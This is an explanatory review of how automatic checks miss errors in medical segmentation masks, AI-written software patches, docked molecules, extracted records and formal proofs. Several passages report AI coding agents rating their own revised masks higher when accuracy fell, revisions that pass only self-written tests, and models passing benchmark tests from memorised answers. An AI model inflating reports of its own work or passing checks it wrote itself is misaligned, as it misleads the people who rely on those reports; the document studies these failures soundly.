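The expert's mask may be wrong. A single stray pixel in the annotation of a small structure can determine the Hausdorff distance, although HD95 is less sensitive to it. The problem is more serious when the reference comes from a network. *IMPACT-Seg* found signs of this in a public collection of CT scans, where TotalSegmentator scored above 0.99 on 1,714 of 17,740 structures (9.7%), CADS on 0.5%, and the study's own network on none. Some of the references may be TotalSegmentator's own output, though the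 study says this is not proof. If they are, they contain the same errors as TotalSegmentator's masks, and scoring those masks against them cannot reveal the errors.

Reporting several scores helps only if they measure different things. Intersection over union, the shared area divided by the total area, equals *D*/(2 − *D*), where *D* is the Dice score, so researchers who report both add no information. A boundary distance, a volume error and a topological measure that takes location into account do add information. Reinke and colleagues found that the organisers of 24% of 138 image-analysis competitions chose their scores because of common practice. The organisers of three competitions had unknowingly used the same score twice under different names.

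### Trying the mask on other patients

For a new patient, one option is to treat the mask as if it were correct and see whether it helps to segment other people's scans. Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, introduced this method, which works as follows:

1. Train a temporary segmentation program on the new scan and its mask alone.
2. Run that program on reference scans that experts have already annotated.
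3. Compare the results with the experts' masks and keep the best score.

The predicted Dice score is

$$\hat{D} = \max_k\ \text{Dice}(S_k, E_k),$$

where *S<sub>k</sub>* is the temporary program's mask of reference scan *k* and *E<sub>k</sub>* is the expert's. The method keeps the best score because a program trained on one patient only works well on similar patients. If a heart mask covers part of a lung, the temporary program learns to label lung as heart and should do badly on every reference scan. The method can therefore catch a misplaced heart that passes every rule about shape.

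Valindria and colleagues tested this on whole-body MRI scans of 35 volunteers, with 15 organs and bones in each. In the most accurate version, the temporary program aligns the new scan with a reference scan and carries the mask across. This version's predictions had a correlation above 0.95 with the true Dice scores and were off by 0.05 to 0.07 on average.

The method failed on the bladder, which is unusually bright in these scans. The program seemed to learn enough from even a badly drawn bladder mask to find the bladder in another scan. In a test with a different version, predicted Hausdorff distances had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true values, so a good predicted Dice score does not rule out a large local error.

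*Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation* (Robinson, Valindria and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to 4,805 heart scans, using 100 reference hearts. The method classified masks as above or below a Dice score of 0.7 with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had deliberately varied the quality of the masks, so the test probably included many obvious failures.

Aligning the scans takes about a minute per image. In *ConfIC-RCA*, Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues (2025) replaced this step with networks that can perform a labelling task from a single example, reducing the time to under a second. Their method also gives a range for the Dice score instead of one number. They run it on calibration images with known scores, find how much the ranges must widen for 90% to contain the true score, and widen the range for each new image by the same amount.

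This only works if new patients resemble the calibration patients. The ranges from one version contained the true score for 82% to 95% of images, depending on which of ten datasets was used. Coverage reached 90% in controlled tests where the calibration and test images came from the same source. Even then, 90% is an average over all patients, and coverage could be much lower for those with rare anatomy. For example, a correct mask of reversed organs might get a low score because no reference patient has them.

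### Predicting the score directly

A network can also learn to predict the Dice score from the scan and the mask. *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling* (2025) describes several such networks, some of which also receive a map of the segmentation network's uncertainty.

*Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a limit of these predictions. The researchers asked general-purpose AI coding agents to write segmentation programs and then improve the resulting masks case by case. In seven runs, the agents first spent an hour training their own Dice predictors. Across all validation masks, the predicted scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.88 with the true ones. When the predictors ranked different versions of the same case's mask, the correlation fell to 0.25.

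The predictors therefore hardly helped the agents repair masks. Of 38 masks that started with a Dice score below 0.5, the agents raised 11 above 0.5 with a predictor and 10 without one. When the researchers told the agents the true Dice score after each attempt, they raised 36 above 0.5. A hospital could use a predictor like this to decide which patients' masks to review first, but should not trust it to pick the best of several masks for one patient.

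### Disagreement between models

When several models segment the same scan, the places where they disagree are more likely to be wrong. *IMPACT-Seg* trains five versions of a network on different parts of its data. If three of them label a voxel as liver and two label it as background, the disagreement at that voxel is 2/5, or 0.4. The average disagreement over all the voxels in a structure is the structure's warning score.

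In the study's tests on CT and MRI scans from outside the training data, a structure counted as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.7. A randomly chosen failure had a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success 92% to 94% of the time. Reviewing the 20% of structures with the highest warning scores would find 75% of the failures for one type of network and 81% for another. A single network's uncertainty predicted failures less well, with a corresponding figure of only 60% for one type of network on MRI.

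These results leave out structures that the network missed entirely, because an empty mask has no voxels to average over. One network missed 75 structures this way and the other missed 88, roughly 2% to 3% of all failures. A rule requiring every organ to be present could catch many of them, but it would also flag patients who have had an organ removed.

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) also found that disagreement, measured as the Dice score between pairs of models, consistently worked better than the other methods tested. But *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that most such methods only produce scores or rankings. A hospital also needs to know how much to show a reviewer and what share of the errors the reviewer would not see.

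### Comparing the checks

Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, compared several checks on MRI scans of the prostate and the hippocampus. Each check ranked the masks from least to most suspicious. For every possible cutoff in that ranking, the researchers calculated the average error (1 − Dice) of the masks below it, then subtracted the result for a perfect ranking. The table gives this excess error, for which lower is better, in hundredths and averaged over hospitals or collections.

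| Check | Prostate | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse classification accuracy | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Disagreement between five models | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Unusual shape | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Unusual image features under the mask | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last two checks use the Mahalanobis distance from correctly segmented cases. Most of the differences between the four checks are too small to show reliably which is best. The shape check does well considering it never uses the scan, probably because most real failures distort the shape. Its measurements, such as roundness and maximum diameter, don't depend on position, so it would miss a well-formed organ in the wrong place.

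The study also shows that pooling scans from different hospitals can make a check look better than it is. Average Dice scores for the prostate ranged from 0.18 at one hospital to 0.89 at another. A check that only recognised which hospital a scan came from could therefore rank the pooled scans fairly well, yet fail to find the bad masks within each hospital. One check based on the whole image had an excess error of 5.5 when the hospitals were pooled and 7.5 when each was tested separately.

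### Old contours on new scans

Radiotherapy teams draw contours, the outlines of a tumour and nearby organs, on a planning scan. They often take another scan before a treatment session, so they can compare a new contour with the earlier one. This should reveal gross errors, such as swapped left and right kidneys, but a difference isn't always an error because some organs move or change shape between sessions.

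*IMPACT-Seg* reports on 40 patients with pancreatic cancer. Each had a planning scan and two later treatment scans, with expert contours of the stomach and bowel near the tumour on all three. When the planning contours were carried over to the treatment scans, they had a Dice score of only 0.69 against the expert contours for those scans. The study's best single network scored 0.74. Two experts who contoured the same ten treatment scans scored 0.85 against each other.

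A contour carried over from an earlier scan would pass most rules about shape, because an expert drew it and it shows this patient's own anatomy, but it is wrong because the bowel has moved since. The low score also reflects differences in how experts drew the contours, but it shows why a comparison with the earlier scan needs a loose cutoff. If the system rejected every new contour with a Dice score below 0.8 against the old one, it would probably reject many correct ones. The cutoff could be much tighter for bones, which hardly change shape.

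A reviewer who looks at the scan can catch errors that these automatic checks miss, but may also accept a contour because it looks neat. Cao and colleagues measured a similar problem in AI agents that looked at the outline drawn over the scan, revised it and rated each version from 0 to 100. The agents' ratings rose in 91% of the 2,107 cases they changed, but the Dice score rose in only 50%. In one case the rating rose from 45 to 65 while the Dice score fell from 0.85 to 0.46.

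Looking at the masks still improved twice as many as it made worse, mainly because the agents trimmed areas that extended too far. Clinicians may judge contours better than these agents. A hospital could test this by mixing some carried-over contours in with the new ones and counting how many its reviewers accept.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement between models reveals an error only if at least one model avoids it. Suppose each of five models is wrong on 10 scans in 100. If their errors were independent, all five would fail on the same scan about once in 100,000. If six of each model's ten errors have a common cause, all five fail together on six scans in every 100, and if they make the same error on those scans, comparing their outputs won't reveal it. Separate tools can also share an error, as both did when they swapped the liver and spleen labels on Rassekh's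 flipped scan.

*Anatomy-Aware Pseudo-Labels and Homotopy-Annealed Hausdorff Supervision for Semi-Supervised Pancreas Segmentation* (Kheyrkhah, Saleknia and colleagues, 2026) reports shared errors in two networks that learn from each other's predictions. A confidence filter selects the predictions each network learns from. Near the edge of the pancreas, it accepted 86% to 91% of voxels, but only about 80% of the accepted labels were correct. The networks tended to make the same mistakes there, so giving more weight to the predictions they agreed on could not fix the problem.

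Shared training labels can defeat all the checks at once. Suppose the annotators always stopped one slice short of the tip of an organ:

- Every network trained on their masks would cut off the tip, so the models would agree.
- A Dice predictor trained on the same masks would rate the shortened organ highly.
- Reverse classification accuracy would too, if its reference masks had the same fault.
- The Dice score in testing would be high, because the test masks would also lack the tip.

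Valindria et al. and Robinson et al. both note that the reference scans can be the ones used to train the segmentation model. Reusing them is convenient but makes the check less independent. Robinson et al. used a separate set of heart scans from another source, which gives the method a better chance of exposing a mistake in the training labels.

### A one-piece rule for the pancreas

Rules can help here because they don't depend on the models' confidence. The pancreas is a single connected organ, so a detached fragment is suspicious even if a network predicts it with high confidence. Kheyrkhah and colleagues used this fact to correct the predictions that their two networks learn from. Their program relabels fragments less than half the size of the largest piece as background and keeps larger ones.

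The researchers checked the rejected fragments against expert masks. In one dataset, 88.8% did not overlap the real pancreas, and in another the rule was right 95.6% of the time. The false fragments were typically about 22 voxels from the main piece. The other 11.2% in the first dataset did contain real pancreas. They were usually closer, and more than half touched the edge of the cropped block of scan the network was processing, where the crop may have split the organ. For this reason, a stricter rule that kept only the largest piece made the results worse.

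With only 12 labelled scans, training with the rule gave a Dice score of 83.3 out of 100, compared with a published 81.8 for the original method. HD95 fell from 5.7 to 5.4 voxels. Deleting fragments from the original method's finished masks gave a Dice score of 82.0 and an HD95 of 5.3 voxels. Training with the rule therefore improved overlap more than deleting fragments did, but improved distance slightly less.

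The study shows that a simple rule can catch errors that get past a confidence filter. It did not test whether disagreement among several independently trained models would have found the same fragments. The rule also could not correct the shared errors at the edge of the pancreas, because a pancreas with a slightly misplaced edge is still in one piece. To address these errors, the researchers pasted blocks of labelled scans, with their expert masks, into the unlabelled scans. This raised the Dice score to 84.4 even without the one-piece rule.

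### Looking for failures nobody has listed

All these checks can flag a bad output without identifying the kind of mistake. *How does My Model Fail?* (Tang, Sinha and Liu, 2025) describes an automatic search for kinds of mistakes in AI-generated pictures. Two people labelled 3,410 pictures as physically plausible or not, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labelled pictures and 5,000 real photographs. They then examined how the classifier made its decisions.

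Their tool is a transcoder, a small network that imitates one layer of a larger one. It turns the layer's input into a long list of numbers, called features, and calculates the layer's output from them. Only a few features are active for any picture, so each tends to respond to a recognisable pattern. Their version, the Matryoshka transcoder, is named after the Russian dolls because it learns nested lists of 128 to 2,048 features, with broad patterns first and finer ones later. For each feature, a language model describes any error shared by the pictures that most activate that feature.

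One feature responded to distorted bodies in tennis scenes and another to garbled text. The human labels recorded only whether a picture was plausible, so the method had to separate the kinds of error itself. The researchers did guide it by giving the annotators examples of common errors and giving the language model a list that included distorted anatomy. They counted a feature as relevant if at least 95% of the pictures that activated it contained an error. The method produced 16.0% relevant features, compared with 12.7% for an ordinary transcoder.

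The cutoff is high because about 74% of the labelled generated pictures contained an error, so even a feature unrelated to errors could have a high share. A feature can also pass the cutoff without identifying a real error. One example in the paper responds to hand-drawn styles, which the language model described as implausible, although a drawing is not physically impossible. A person therefore has to check each discovery.

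Using more features reveals more kinds of error but takes more work to check. Increasing the number of features from 1,024 to 16,384 raised the number of relevant ones from 170 to 1,896, but the relevant share fell from 17.2% to 11.6%. Tang and colleagues warn that the method may still miss rare errors that have few training examples.

The study did not use medical images. To apply the method to heart masks, developers would need a classifier trained on many correct and incorrect masks along with their scans.

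### Turning a failure into a rule

Once someone has found a new kind of failure, developers can write a rule against it. They should test the rule on stored examples of the failure and on a varied set of correct masks, including some from patients with unusual anatomy, because every new rule can add false alarms. The strictest version of the pancreas rule, for example, deleted real tissue. Some failures, such as a heart in the wrong place, can't be caught by a rule that checks only the mask.

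A hospital can estimate how often new types of error will appear. Suppose it has sorted 200 errors into types, and ten of the types have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next error will be of a new type is about 10/200, or 5%. This assumes that future patients and software resemble past ones, and it excludes any type of error that the hospital's checks always miss.

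To find errors that pass every rule, experts have to examine a random sample of the masks that passed. Valindria and colleagues mention random checks against new expert masks, but note that these give only a rough idea of a method's average performance. The sample may also miss the errors. If 1% of passing masks were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>). At about 20 minutes per heart, drawing the expert masks for that sample would take 100 hours.

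## The same gap in software patches, molecules and other structured outputs

Few of the imaging studies counted the masks that passed every rule but were still wrong, whereas software repair researchers have counted the equivalent errors for more than a decade.

A repair program takes code with a bug and produces a patch, a set of edits meant to fix it. A test suite usually checks the patch by running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with expected ones. It has the same role as the anatomical rules for a segmentation mask. Like a mask, a patch has parts that depend on each other, so an edit in one file can break code in another.

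Software repair researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026, *ComPass*). For heart masks, the equivalent term was *valid*, and *plausible* meant something stronger. Calling these patches "test-passing" avoids confusion.

### Eleven correct patches out of 84

Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, ran three repair programs on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java software. The programs found 84 patches that passed the tests, covering 47 of the bugs. The researchers compared each patch by hand with the developers' fix. They judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and lacked the expertise to decide on the other 12.

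One of the three programs, jKali, can only delete or skip code. If deleting a feature makes every test pass, the tests don't check that the feature works. Similarly, a blank heart mask passes the rules against holes and duplicate parts because those rules don't check that the heart is present.

### Tests that separate two patches

AI companies have often measured coding models with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and edits the code, and it succeeds if the edited code passes hidden tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 test-passing patches from three AI tools.

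Wang and colleagues began with tests that the projects' developers had already written. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the bug. When the researchers ran all the other test files too, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the tools' success rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

Next they built PatchDiff, a program that looks for differences between an AI tool's patch and the developers' fix:

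1. It finds functions that lead to the edited code and that developers already test directly.
2. It shows a language model both patches and asks for tests that pass with one and fail with the other.
3. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. One was for SymPy, an algebra program that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. A bug made it reject ordinary points too when its "evaluate" setting was off. The developers corrected the check, while the AI tool's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off, so SymPy accepted both ordinary and imaginary points. PatchDiff's test used an imaginary point with the setting off, a case that the benchmark's tests did not cover.

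A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and found 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, usually because the description didn't specify what the code should do. One bug report, for example, described an error when saving a figure. The developers' patch and the AI tool's patch both removed the error, but with the AI tool's patch, a reloaded figure lost its link to the drawing window. Nobody had specified whether it should keep the link.

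Half of the 22 incorrect patches had passed all the developers' tests. From the sample, the researchers estimate that 11.0% of all test-passing patches were wrong. Counting these as correct overstated success rates by 6.2 percentage points according to the study's abstract, or 6.4 according to its main text. The second figure fits the study's other results better. If all undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31% instead of 11%. Neither estimate includes errors among the 594 patches that passed both checks, because nobody inspected them.

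An error rate of 11% is far lower than the 73% on Defects4J, where 61 of 84 patches were wrong. The bugs and the tools both differ, so the comparison is rough. The older programs also searched for edits until the tests passed, whereas the AI tools never saw the benchmark's tests, so passing those tests is better evidence that the AI tools' patches are correct.

### Revising a patch until it passes

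Coding agents now write their own tests and revise their patches until those tests pass. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 33 studies, ranging from early repair programs to these agents. It does not combine them into one error rate because they start from different sets of patches and define "correct" differently.

One of the studies gave two older language models 449 repair tasks and tests that another program had generated. The table groups the patches that passed those tests by their results on hidden tests.

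| Model | Stage | Passed generated tests | Also passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First patch | 229 | 179 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 187 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | First patch | 176 | 118 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 127 | 71 |

After revision, each model had eight or nine more patches that passed the hidden tests, but also 13 or 14 more that passed only the generated tests. Passing the generated tests was therefore weaker evidence that a patch was correct after revision than before. Automatic repair had the same effect on the checks for heart masks.

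Generated tests are also hard to trust for judging patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) checks them on 619 tasks against large pools of correct and incorrect patches. The usual standard for a good test is that it fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' fix. Wu and colleagues report that, in the best configuration, the generated tests met this standard on 59% of tasks. Only 9% of tasks had tests that also accepted every correct patch in the pool and rejected every incorrect one. This second standard is strict, since one misjudged patch fails the whole task. The "correct" and "incorrect" labels come from each benchmark's official tests, so any mistakes in those tests carry over to the labels.

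Sometimes a faulty program is part of the system used to test it. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment on PHP, a programming language, in which the patched PHP interpreter was used to help determine whether it had passed.

### Tests that reject correct patches

More tests can only shrink the set of patches that pass, but some of the newly rejected patches may be correct. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved reliably. At least six engineers looked at each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

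- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One suite imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working patch that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One description explained a single bug, but the tests also covered two others that developers had fixed at the same time.
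- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. A model that remembers a name can pass a test that requires it even when the task description doesn't state it, so passing a faulty test can reflect memory rather than skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

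OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but overly strict tests may be even more common there. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags such tests in 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. The study then had a language model loosen the tests and regraded existing patches. On the flagged tasks, 61% of the patches that had failed only these tests now passed. On unflagged tasks, forcing the model to loosen the tests let 29% of such patches pass. Some of those patches were probably wrong, since nothing suggested that the original tests were too strict.

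Programs that filter out suspicious patches have the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. Wu and colleagues discuss one called PATCH-SIM, which is based on the assumption that a good patch hardly changes how the program runs on tests it already passed. In its first evaluation, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 incorrect patches and none of 29 correct ones. However, it rejected 16 of 194 developer-written patches. In a later study of ten repair tools, it reduced the number of correct first-choice patches from 176 to 127. A newer filter, PRISM, raised that number to 185.

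A filter can also learn from examples. Zhang and colleagues built one that judged 88% of 2,274 Defects4J patches correctly. Its usefulness depends on how many patches are wrong to begin with. Wu and colleagues mention another collection of 1,988 test-passing patches, of which only 83 were correct. A filter that judged 88% of each kind correctly would accept 73 correct patches and 229 incorrect ones, so only about a quarter of the accepted patches would be right. The real result could be worse, because learned filters lost accuracy on that collection.

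### Would a maintainer merge it?

Some newer evaluations test whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would merge a patch into their code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports one such study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

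Maintainers' decisions also vary. They accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had already merged, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style, so the result does not mean that half of the patches were incorrect. The agents also had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

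Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blocking ones, which a patch must meet to score anything, and others that affect only its score. Task writers look for gaps in the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. They also write an unusual but correct solution and check that it isn't rejected. Where a test depends on a detail such as a function's name, a language model can adapt the test to the patch.

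The criteria cover more than a patch's behaviour. In one task, a model had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) puts more weight on what a programmer should infer from a short request. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the patch should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

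These criteria cover much more of what maintainers want than a few tests do, but a list of criteria can still leave things out. Some of the criteria depend on a language model's judgement, and Cognition includes its own model in the ranking. The reference answers also needed correcting. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and one of Cognition's audits found a security hole in a project's own code.

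### Molecules that fit in the wrong place

Drug designers use docking programs to predict how a small molecule sits inside a protein. The prediction, called a pose, gives a position for every atom. Researchers compare it with a pose measured by experiment, using the root-mean-square deviation:

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert a_i - b_i \rVert^2},$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the predicted and measured positions of atom *i*. By convention, a pose counts as accurate if the RMSD is at most 2 ångströms, a little more than the length of a typical chemical bond.

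An accurate pose can still be physically impossible. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023) introduced PoseBusters, a set of checks on properties including the molecule's bond lengths and angles, ring flatness, internal energy and overlap with the protein. They compared several neural networks with two older programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina. The table gives the results for DiffDock, the best network, on 85 well-known protein-molecule complexes.

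| Program | Accurate | Accurate and passes every check |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | 67% | 64% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% |

DiffDock led on accuracy alone but came last once the checks were applied. On newer complexes, the checks cut the share of its predictions counted as correct from 38% to 12%, and Vina's only from 60% to 58%. The checks caught many errors that the distance measure had missed.

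These checks are much less useful for finding a well-formed molecule in the wrong place. Vina keeps bond lengths and angles fixed and penalises overlap with the protein, so it rarely produces an impossible molecule. Yet about 40% of its poses on the newer complexes were inaccurate, and most of those probably passed the checks. Networks have since improved, and in 2024 AlphaFold 3 placed about 76% of molecules accurately (within 2 ångströms) on an earlier version of the same test set.

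Suppose a rod-shaped molecule 10 ångströms long lies in a straight channel in the protein, and a program predicts it back to front. An atom at distance *x* from the middle is then 2*x* from its true position, which gives an RMSD of 10/√3, or 5.8 ångströms, over the whole rod. The molecule's shape hasn't changed, and if the channel is wide enough, nothing overlaps. The pose therefore passes checks on shape and overlap, but chemical groups that should touch one end of the channel are at the other.

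### Right fields, wrong values

Hospitals and companies use language models to turn documents into database records with a fixed format, such as a date followed by a number between 0 and 100. As the model writes, a program can guarantee the format by blocking every next symbol that would break it. This works like the output layer that gives invalid answers zero probability.

Suppose a heart report reads "ejection fraction 35%, down from 55% in March", and the model records 55 as the current value. The value is a number in the right field and the right range. A stricter rule could require the number to appear in the report, but 55 does appear there, so finding the error requires reading the sentence.

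A format can also cause errors. If a field must contain a number and the report gives none, the model has to invent one. Allowing "not stated" as an answer fixes this, although the model can then give that answer even when the report includes the value.

Small error rates add up across a record. If a record has 12 fields and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, only 78% of records are entirely right (0.98<sup>12</sup>), even though all have the correct format.

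### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Proof checkers such as Lean test every step of a mathematical proof. If the checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express what its author meant.

Take the problem of finding positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* such that

$$\frac{x}{y+z} + \frac{y}{z+x} + \frac{z}{x+y} = 4.$$

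Finding positive whole numbers a, b and c such that a/(b+c) + b/(a+c) + c/(a+b) = 4 is famously hard, because the smallest solution has numbers of about 80 digits. But if someone states the problem in Lean using its natural number type, division rounds down, so 1/9 is 0. The numbers 8, 1 and 1 then solve it, since 8/2 + 1/9 + 1/9 becomes 4 + 0 + 0. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because the formal statement is true. With ordinary fractions the sum is about 4.22, so these numbers don't solve the original problem.

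The author could prevent this by using rational numbers. A reader can also spot the mistake without following the proof, since the statement is only one line long. Mistakes are harder to spot when a statement relies on long chains of definitions, any of which could contain a similar one. The program specifications described earlier, such as the one that confused "no common factor" with "not both even", have the same weakness.

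### How the cases compare

| Output | What the rules cover | Independent check | Cost of an error that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart mask | Shape and connections, but not position or size | An expert who reads the scan | A wrong measurement or treatment |
| Software patch | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Hidden tests or a maintainer's review | A new bug or security hole, which developers can often reverse |
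| Docked molecule | Chemistry and overlap, but not the right place | An experiment on the protein | Wasted laboratory work |
| Extracted record | The format | The original document | A wrong value in every later use of the record |
| Formal proof | Every step, but not the meaning of the statement | A reader who knows the intended statement | Later results that rely on something nobody proved |

Formal proof comes closest to a complete check, and checking for a fixed format is the furthest from one. Yet a record extracted from a document into a fixed format is among the easiest outputs to verify, because the answer is usually in the document. A designer choosing where to use automatic checks therefore needs to know both how much the rules cover and how easily someone can find the remaining errors.

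When every output passes a check, as with repaired heart masks, the check cannot reveal errors. Every record with an enforced format has the right fields, and every accepted proof is sound, so people can find errors only by comparing the record with its source document or the proved statement with the intended theorem.

The most useful extra evidence also comes from a source that the producer of the output did not use to pass the original checks. Hidden tests exposed faulty patches that generated tests had accepted, and comparison with a measured structure shows when a well-formed molecule is in the wrong place. A second check based on the same mistaken reading of the task would probably accept the same errors. If an agent misunderstands a bug report and then writes both the patch and the tests, the patch can pass every test and leave the bug in place.
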